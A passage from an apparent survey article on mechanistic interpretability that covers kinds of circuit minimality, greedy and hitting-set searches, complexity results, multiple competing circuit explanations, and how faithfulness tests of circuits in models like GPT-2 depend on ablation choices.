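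These experiments suggest that sparse and dense models can share features and strategies, but the dense model may still spread the work over many more parts. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights have an understandable role in weight-sparse models, but not in the dense model used for comparison. Dense models can still be traced neuron by neuron, since Arora and colleagues found their MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as learned features. Researchers can use a sparse model to decide which mechanism to look for in a dense one, but they still have to find and test the dense model's own components.

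## What makes an explanation minimal, and can a minimal one be computed?

Researchers who want a short explanation usually look for the smallest circuit that still does the task, as Gao and colleagues did in their weight-sparse models. But "minimal" can mean that removing any single part makes the circuit fail, or, much more strongly, that no smaller circuit in the network does the task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality and proves which search methods reach each one. The weaker kinds are easy to reach but can leave a circuit full of unnecessary parts. No known method finds the strongest kind efficiently in every network, and there is good reason to think none exists.

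### Four kinds of minimality

All four definitions apply to a circuit that already passes a chosen faithfulness test, such as keeping the logit difference within 0.2 of the model's.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part that it can't do without.
- A locally minimal circuit fails if it loses any single part.
- A subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit, so it fails if it loses any group of parts. The minimal sufficient sets in the earlier examples are of this kind.
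- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts of any faithful circuit in the network.

Each kind of minimality implies the ones above it in the list. Hadad and colleagues separate them with a small network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network combines six parts by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0.$$

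Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs $x_2$. Removing a part means setting it to 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs.

| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, v6 | yes | no | no | no |
| v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| v1, v2, v3 | yes | yes | no | no |
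| v2, v4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| v1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the top row, v6 does nothing. The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 fails if it loses v2 alone, but it works if it loses v2 and v3 together. The pair v2 and v4 gives $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and neither part is enough alone. (Hadad and colleagues present the five-part circuit as only quasi-minimal, but it fails without any one of its parts, so it is locally minimal too.)

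This network has five subset-minimal circuits: v1 alone, v2 with v4, v2 with v5, v3 with v4, and v3 with v5. No part belongs to all five, so an explanation that includes only the parts they share would be empty. An explanation that includes every part found in at least one circuit would have five parts, all but v6.

The smallest circuit isn't clearly the right explanation either. We could say that v1 produces the output and the other parts cancel. But v1, v3 and v5 also cancel, since $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = 0$, so we could equally say that v2 and v4 produce the output. The only reason to prefer the first explanation is that it is shorter.

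### Removing one part at a time

The usual search is greedy, as in ACDC. It starts with the whole network and permanently removes each part if the circuit stays faithful without it.

On the XOR network, the greedy search removes only v6. Removing any one of the other five parts changes the output on some input, so the search keeps all five, whatever order it tests them in. To reach a smaller circuit, it would have to remove several parts at once, such as both v2 and v3, or both v4 and v5. Further passes over the parts don't help, because they guarantee only local minimality, which the five-part circuit already has.

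The result can be much larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues also describe a network with the output

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x,$$

where $x$ is between 0 and 1. The third part is enough, but removing any single part changes the output, so the greedy search keeps all three. With $m$ cancelling pairs instead of one, it keeps $2m + 1$ parts where one would do.

A faster search gives an even weaker guarantee. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes a binary search that puts the parts in order and looks for one where removing every earlier part leaves a faithful circuit, but removing that part as well breaks it. This shows that one part matters and leaves the others untested. On the XOR network, with the parts in order from v1 to v6, the search returns the whole network. For the 156 components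 of GPT-2 small, the binary search needs at most 8 tests, a single greedy pass needs 156, and repeated passes could need up to 12,246.

### When adding parts can't make a circuit fail

A greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. To see why, suppose the search ended with a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller faithful circuit $C'$. Then some part of $C$ is not in $C'$. When the search tried removing that part, the remaining parts included all of $C'$, so by monotonicity they formed a faithful circuit. The search would therefore have removed the part, which contradicts its being in $C$.

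The XOR network isn't monotone under this test. The circuit v1 is faithful, but adding v2 makes it unfaithful because it then outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and adding v3 makes it faithful again. GPT-2 small behaves similarly on the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit of 13 heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, but the 26-head circuit that contains it was off by 0.46, so only the smaller circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.2. It is therefore risky to assume monotonicity when some heads counteract others.

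Hadad and colleagues get monotonicity by making the test stricter. Instead of giving the removed parts one fixed value, they require the circuit to stay faithful for every combination of values that those parts could take over a range of inputs. When the experimenter adds a part back, it takes a value that the test has already covered, so the larger circuit passes too. (Their proof assumes that parts inside the circuit keep their normal values. In a deep network, changing one part can also change the ones after it.)

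The range has to include combinations in which different parts take their values from different inputs. If all the removed parts in the XOR network had to take their values from the same input, v2 and v3 would still cancel when both were removed, so v1, v4 and v5 would pass. Adding v3 back would break the circuit, because v2 could then differ from v3.

If the removed parts can vary independently, the only subset-minimal circuit is v1 to v5, which the greedy search found. Whether this circuit has four unnecessary parts or none depends on what replaces the removed parts. Setting them to zero shows which parts are enough to produce the output when the rest of the network is inactive. Letting them vary shows which parts must be held fixed so that the rest of the network can't change the output, even through parts that normally cancel out.

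### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a group of parts that has at least one member in every faithful circuit. If the test is monotone, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full network breaks the behaviour.

Suppose a network's behaviour requires part A and at least one of parts B1 and B2. Its minimal circuits are {A, B1} and {A, B2}. Removing A breaks the behaviour, and so does removing B1 and B2 together, so the minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B1, B2}.

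These two families determine each other. A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. A hitting set for the two blocking sets must contain A and either B1 or B2, so the minimal hitting sets are the two minimal circuits. A hitting set for the two circuits must contain either A or both B1 and B2, so the minimal hitting sets are the two blocking sets. Hadad and colleagues prove that, with a monotone test, a smallest hitting set of the blocking sets is always a cardinally minimal circuit, and a smallest hitting set of the faithful circuits is always a smallest blocking set.

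They use this to search for the smallest circuit from the other direction. In the example, the method works as follows.

1. Remove each part separately. Only removing A breaks the behaviour, so the smallest hitting set is {A}. It isn't faithful, so the search continues.
2. Remove the pairs that don't contain a known blocking set. The only one is B1 and B2, and removing it breaks the behaviour.
3. Find the smallest set that hits both {A} and {B1, B2}. This is A with either B1 or B2. It is faithful, so no smaller circuit can be.

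Even if the search stops early, the size of its hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues tried groups of up to three neurons on a digit-recognition network with about 30 neurons. The greedy circuit sometimes matched this bound, which proves that it was the smallest possible in those cases. But the number of groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

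The bound also depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, setting any one of v1 to v5 to zero breaks the full network, so the hitting set has five members even though v1 alone is faithful.

Blocking sets can also make the explanation more complete. The circuit {A, B1} leaves out B2, but the two blocking sets give the full condition: the network needs A and at least one of B1 and B2.

A list of minimal blocking sets can be much shorter than a list of minimal circuits. If a task has ten steps and two interchangeable heads for each step, it has 1,024 minimal circuits but only ten minimal blocking sets. But the list can also be longer. In the earlier example of ten neurons, any six of which were enough, there are 252 minimal blocking sets and 210 minimal circuits.

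### Sufficient reasons in formal explainable AI

The same duality was already known for explanations that name features of the input instead of parts of the network. Formal explainable AI is the study of such explanations with mathematical guarantees. Its central idea is the sufficient reason, a subset-minimal set of input features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. For an input $x$ and a set of features $S$, this requires

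$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest take theirs from $z$.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a classifier for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades aren't high. The two sufficient reasons for admitting him are the exam with the previous application, and the exam with the work experience.

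Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason as the disjunction of all the sufficient reasons. For Greg, it is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience, which has the same form as "A and at least one of B1 and B2". It includes both alternatives that applied to Greg but leaves out high grades, which could matter for another applicant. According to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially while the complete reason stays compact.

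The counterpart of a blocking set is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that could alter the decision if they changed. Greg's decision has two, the exam result alone and the previous application together with the work experience. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues built on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems to prove that the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A feature therefore appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. By the same argument, if the test for circuits is monotone, every part of any minimal circuit appears in at least one minimal blocking set.

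Sufficient reasons are automatically monotone because they have to hold for every value of the other features, so fixing more features only leaves fewer cases to check. But this requirement often makes the reasons too long to be useful, and many researchers now require only that the decision hold with a certain probability.

That change removes the guarantee. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 unless $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and all four inputs are equally likely. We want to explain its output of 1 on the input (1, 1). With no features fixed, the output is 1 in 75% of cases. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ lowers this to 50%. If the threshold is 70%, the empty set passes but the larger set $\{x_1\}$ fails.

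Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that monotonicity does hold when the probability is averaged over all inputs. In the example, the average chance that the output stays the same is 62.5% with nothing fixed and 75% with $x_1$ fixed. A greedy search therefore always finds a subset-minimal set of features for a classifier's overall behaviour, although it may not for a single decision. Averaging doesn't guarantee monotonicity for circuits. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts, and their larger circuit was still less faithful than the smaller one inside it.

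### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even with a monotone test, a greedy search guarantees only subset minimality. Adolfi and colleagues studied how much computation stronger guarantees would need. They treated each neuron of a multilayer perceptron as a part and asked whether a method could run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists generally consider such methods efficient.

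Their results use several classes of problem:

- A problem is in NP if we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, we can run a proposed circuit on one input and compare its output with the network's. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. An efficient method for one would solve them all, and most researchers believe that there is no such method.
- A problem is in coNP if we can check a counterexample in polynomial time.
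- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?" Even checking a proposed circuit may mean searching through all the inputs, so researchers believe that the hardest of these problems are harder than those in NP.
- #P is the class for counting the solutions to NP problems.

A problem is "hard" for a complexity class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

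| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a blocking set of at most $k$ neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any $k$ neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
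| How many faithful circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which circuit is faithful and has one known indispensable neuron? | polynomial time | open |

Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Finding a small faithful circuit stays hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, so making networks shallower would not be enough to make the search easy.

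Explanations over inputs can be even harder to compute. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision of a multilayer perceptron is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and that checking whether a given reason is sufficient is coNP-complete. Checking is hard because a sufficient reason has to hold for every value of the remaining features, whereas we can check a circuit on one input with a single run. Hadad and colleagues' strict test for circuits makes the greedy search reliable but has the same drawback, because each step requires a proof about a whole range of activations, and exact proofs of this kind are NP-hard for ReLU networks.

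These worst-case results show that no efficient method works on every network, but trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also leave open whether it is hard to find a subset-minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter.

They argue that ACDC runs too fast to solve the hard problems in general and is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and its performance varies with the task and settings. Researchers who need more than quasi-minimal circuits can translate the NP-complete questions into logical satisfiability problems. Good solvers exist for these problems, but they can still be slow on some networks.

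Some questions about redundancy also become manageable when researchers ask them about a small group of parts, because the time needed to check whether an output survives every possible removal depends mainly on the size of the group. The full 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small has about 67 million subsets, but its eight backup heads have only 256, so an experimenter could test all of them on a given prompt.

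## Does an output have one minimal explanation or many?

The XOR network that Hadad and colleagues analysed has five subset-minimal circuits, but they chose it as an illustration. Méloux and colleagues asked whether trained networks are ambiguous in the same way, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values.

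### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their first example is a network that computes XOR perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They searched for explanations in two directions.

The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

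Researchers started with an algorithm for XOR, written as a formula with intermediate steps, and looked for neurons that could stand for each step. A match was perfect if swapping those neurons' activations between inputs always had the effect that the formula predicted, as in distributed alignment search. Both formulas they tried matched perfectly, and together they had 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons.

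In another XOR network of the same size, they tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four matched. Some of these hardly differ. For example, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" can use the same two neurons for their intermediate steps, with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. But each formula also fits a different pair of neurons, which is a real difference in where the computation happens.

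The readings of a single circuit can also differ less than their number suggests. In one circuit, two neurons P and Q feed the output, which can be read as "not P" or as "Q and not P". These readings disagree only if P and Q are both 0, and no input to the network produces that state. An experimenter would have to set both neurons to 0 to tell the readings apart, and the search that starts from circuits doesn't use such interventions.

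Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. The circuit search's count is an underestimate, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the largest circuits to save time. No network had exactly one reading of one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of one algorithm.

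Changes to training did little to narrow down the explanations. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a lower error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

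*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study of similar small networks, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with unique circuits, so the smaller circuits in weight-sparse models may still have alternatives.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so if the whole network has one valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

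### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Having several explanations is often harmless. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism point out that two explanations can answer different questions about the same event, or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour and the type of explanation, so the alternative explanations compete with one another.

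One view is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If it only has to predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it, any explanation that does so is good enough. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues relied partly on this view in replying to the charge of interpretability illusions, since swapping activations is useful if it reliably changes the output, even if it doesn't follow the network's normal pathway.

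This defence works only for the predictions on which the explanations agree. In the earlier toy model, where the task needs head D and at least one of heads A and B, the circuits "D and A" and "D and B" both predict the normal output. But if an experimenter ablates A, the first predicts failure and the second predicts success, so someone who plans to intervene can't treat them as equivalent.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. In the toy model, this would rule out both two-head circuits, because each leaves out one of the two copying heads, and that omission can't be justified causally. They also suggest testing explanations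 against several criteria at once, but leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable.

### Alternatives in language models

No one can list every explanation of a language model's output, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz did this with groups of 12 for two-step questions such as the one about *The Lion King*. In the table, a subset flips the answer if patching it makes the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". Disjoint subsets share no neurons.

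| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Size of the smallest flipping subset | Of these, questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Yavuz found disjoint subsets mostly where the model was unsure of its original answer, possibly because a smaller effect is enough to flip such an answer. If the neurons' effects add up, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only if the whole group has more than twice the effect needed. That is easier when the model barely prefers "Scar". Larger groups had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' separate effects, so disjoint subsets could exist even when the whole group has less than twice the effect needed. The number of minimal sets therefore depends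 on how strongly the model prefers its original answer as well as on how it stores the information.

Patching the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question also considerably reduced the preference for the right answer. So part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer, which didn't require information about Simba.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 that perform the Mary and John task. They trained a mask over the network's edges, then a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. Each circuit had to work with all other edges set to zero. They call such a circuit a sheaf.

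Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, while random sets of the same sizes would be expected to share about 46. The set of edges common to all circuits kept shrinking as the number of circuits grew to 20. One circuit had only three edges, and the search could still find good circuits after any one of those edges was removed.

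Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task side by side during normal operation, but their own removal test makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though the rest of the network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were an independent pathway in the intact model, it should have preserved much of the accuracy. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when most of the network is switched off. Chang and Bergen's experiment with random weights is also relevant because it showed that a trained mask can find a subnetwork for a task the network never learned.

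### Different edges, same function

Two circuits with different edges may still describe the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence of random words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again, and the model has to supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. ACDC produced 75 circuits, from three samples of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

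The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, where overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. But circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the variation came from drawing a new sample of prompts.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others. Across the five models, the other bands gained 81% to 97% as much as the band the edges came from. The extra edges evidently helped across bands and happened to appear in only one condition's circuits. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

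The test can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Edges specific to copying did not help with recall, and vice versa.

The circuits are not perfect substitutes, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right 92% of the time on common words, but circuits found with common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between bands at the final position, and the output nearly always followed the swap. These swaps worked best in late layers, so they show that the model represents its answer in the same form for both bands, but they are weaker evidence that the same heads computed it.

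Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding several circuits: the search is unstable, one mechanism contains several valid subgraphs, or the model has several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two. Establishing the third would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

Circuits for other tasks can transfer less well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B for tracking which item belongs to which entity did poorly on more complex versions of the task. In a Qwen model, a circuit became steadily less faithful as the relevant position moved away from the one used to find the circuit.

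### Different analyses, different functions

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small that were not interchangeable. Mahale varied seven choices: the edge-scoring method, the ablation method, the type of corrupted prompt, the success metric, the threshold, the version of the prompts, and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

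The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominated and how widely the work was spread, like one a company might file under the EU AI Act. Two analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The behaviour was attributed mainly to early layers in about 48% of the circuits and to late layers in 44%. Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, the dominant layers still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

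Pairs of circuits agreed on whether the model got the answer right in 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence against the view that different circuits are versions of a single mechanism.

The two studies' designs differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

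- Makou and colleagues used one search method and one type of ablation and varied only the inputs. Mahale varied the method itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe a circuit as a joint product of the model and the procedure used to estimate it, so changing the procedure can change what the circuit does.
- Apart from those in the smallest model, all of Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones. Circuits that are guessing will not succeed on the same examples.
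- More than half of Mahale's circuits passed a test of how much damage their removal causes. Head D in the toy model would pass such a test even though it can't do the task alone.
- Mahale used fast gradient-based searches. When Makou and colleagues tried one of these at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, it recovered at most 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models.
- Copying a sequence may involve a single mechanism, while the Mary and John task involves several kinds of head, some of which oppose each other.

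The studies also measured agreement differently. Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, well above 60%. But these circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The transfer tests are therefore much better evidence of a shared function than the agreement on individual examples.

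Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large, accurate circuits, so poor circuits don't account for all of Mahale's result. But accurate circuits make few errors, so for them kappa measures only whether those few errors coincide. A direct comparison would run Makou and colleagues' transfer tests on the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid.

### Ways to report several explanations

A researcher who finds several circuits can report one of them, only the parts they all share, every part that appears in any of them, or all the circuits as alternatives. The table shows these options for the toy model.

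| Report | In the toy model | Good for | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | D and A | showing how little is enough | that B could replace A |
| Shared core | D | finding parts that every circuit needs | that the task also needs A or B |
| Union | D, A and B | listing every part that may be involved | that A or B alone is enough |
| Family | D, with A or B | predicting what happens when parts are removed | how much each part normally contributes |

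A shared core may be useless on its own. It is empty for the XOR network, and it shrank as Chen, Jin and colleagues found more circuits. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, the edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest.

Keeping the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions worked much better, closing at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits in the four larger models. But a majority vote can hide alternatives while making the result look stable. Suppose each of five circuits contains D and exactly one of A and B. One of these two heads must appear in at least three circuits, so the majority core will always be a working circuit with one copying head. It would not show the other head, even if that head appeared in two of the five circuits. With three interchangeable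 heads, two could appear in two circuits each and the third in one, and the majority core would contain none of them.

The union includes all the alternative explanations, but it can grow to cover much of the network, and it may not work as a circuit. In the XOR network, v1 alone is faithful, and so is the pair v2 and v4. Their union outputs $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = 0$ for every input.

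When there is little redundancy, giving the whole family of minimal explanations seems best, because "D, with A or B" is barely longer than a list and shows what can replace what. A family of 45,543 explanations is too large to list usefully, so larger families need a shorter description, such as their blocking sets or a rule like "any six of these ten neurons". The family will also be incomplete if the search misses any explanations.

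### Certifying the stable parts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, replace the informal majority vote with a guarantee. Their method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs a circuit search on the rest, and repeats this many times. It certifies a component as "in" if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as "out" if the search rejects it in more than that share. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions stay the same for any dataset that differs by at most $r$ examples, where

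$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Raising $p_{\text{del}}$ to 0.99 gives $r = 59$, but each search then sees only about 1% of the data.

On the Mary and John task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small needed 12.9% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, while the circuit found by the ordinary search needed 30%. In an image classifier, the method's circuit for "digital watch" kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped neurons that respond to hands and wrists.

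Certified circuits scored 95% on ordinary photographs, compared with 78% for the full network, but each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit for the digital watch class could therefore score 100% by outputting "digital watch" for every image. On a set of difficult images, certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits were clearly not reproducing the network's behaviour.

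The guarantee covers changes to the dataset, but it doesn't ensure that a circuit is unique or complete. If a search keeps A on about half of the samples and B on the others, the method abstains on both and certifies only D. If the search always tries removing B first, it keeps A every time, and the method certifies A although B would do just as well. Publishing the selection rates for the abstained components would help with the first problem, since two heads are probably alternatives if the search keeps one or the other but not both. Researchers would have to vary the search as well as the data to detect the second problem.

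Mahale proposes that a company submitting an explanation to a regulator list the analysis choices that a competent researcher could defend, run the analysis with each one, and report what share of the resulting circuits support its statement. For GPT-2 small, 41% of the circuits supported the most common statement, below the 80% that Mahale's most lenient standard requires. A regulator wouldn't have to decide which analysis was right, but the share would depend on which analyses the company chose to include.

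## How far can a test of completeness be trusted?

The choices that Mahale varied when searching for circuits also affect tests of those circuits. In the original study, the circuit for the Mary and John task reached 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but other reasonable procedures give the same circuit a much lower score or one well over 100%. Stricter tests rule out more ways for an explanation to be wrong, but their results still depend on what the experimenter replaces, what they replace it with, and which inputs the test covers.

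### Faithfulness under ablation

The least strict test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. A pass shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour on average, for one set of prompts and one kind of replacement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind such a test: the size of the parts; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt; and whether to ablate the circuit or the rest of the model. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

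They then retested the Mary and John circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised its score substantially. The score fell when they replaced activations with ones from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

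The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit on one prompt, and 0.5 for the model and 1 for the circuit on another. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average by the model's, which here would give 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, would give 138%. Miller and colleagues found scores as high as tens of thousands of percent on single prompts, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

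Another problem arises when a search selects individual edges but the test keeps every outgoing edge of the selected components. If a head has 50 outgoing edges and the search selects one, the test still lets the head's normal output reach all 50 later components, so the score depends on 49 connections that aren't in the circuit. Makou and colleagues measured this effect on their copying task, using only the edges shared by their circuits for all five word-frequency conditions. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to 97%.

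The extra edges helped with copying, but the Mary and John circuit scored higher when only the selected edges were tested. So keeping more of the network doesn't necessarily raise the score. If a circuit is a set of edges, the test should keep only those edges.

The right replacement value is less obvious. Makou and colleagues' circuits for the larger models did well under resampling but performed roughly at chance under zero ablation. A replacement can also make neurons seem to carry information that they don't. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, although they supplied only a nearly constant signal.

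That group of neurons had passed several common checks. Zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect, the chosen neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the chosen neurons on ten new questions lowered the preference by 24%. But their activations hardly varied between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Only swapping in their values from other capital questions revealed the problem.

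Whether a constant signal belongs in the circuit depends on the question being asked. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with tiny transformers made by Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One of these transformers computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has an edge that matters only because it carries the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but works without it under resampling, which replaces the positions with identical ones.

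An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and used it to score three search methods that relied on resampling. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the resampling circuit instead. Every method recovered it perfectly. A benchmark therefore has to specify the ablation that defines its "correct" circuit.

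### Three statistical tests

A faithfulness score has no natural pass mark. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. With the tolerance used, the circuit may do better on anywhere from 40% to 60% of prompts.
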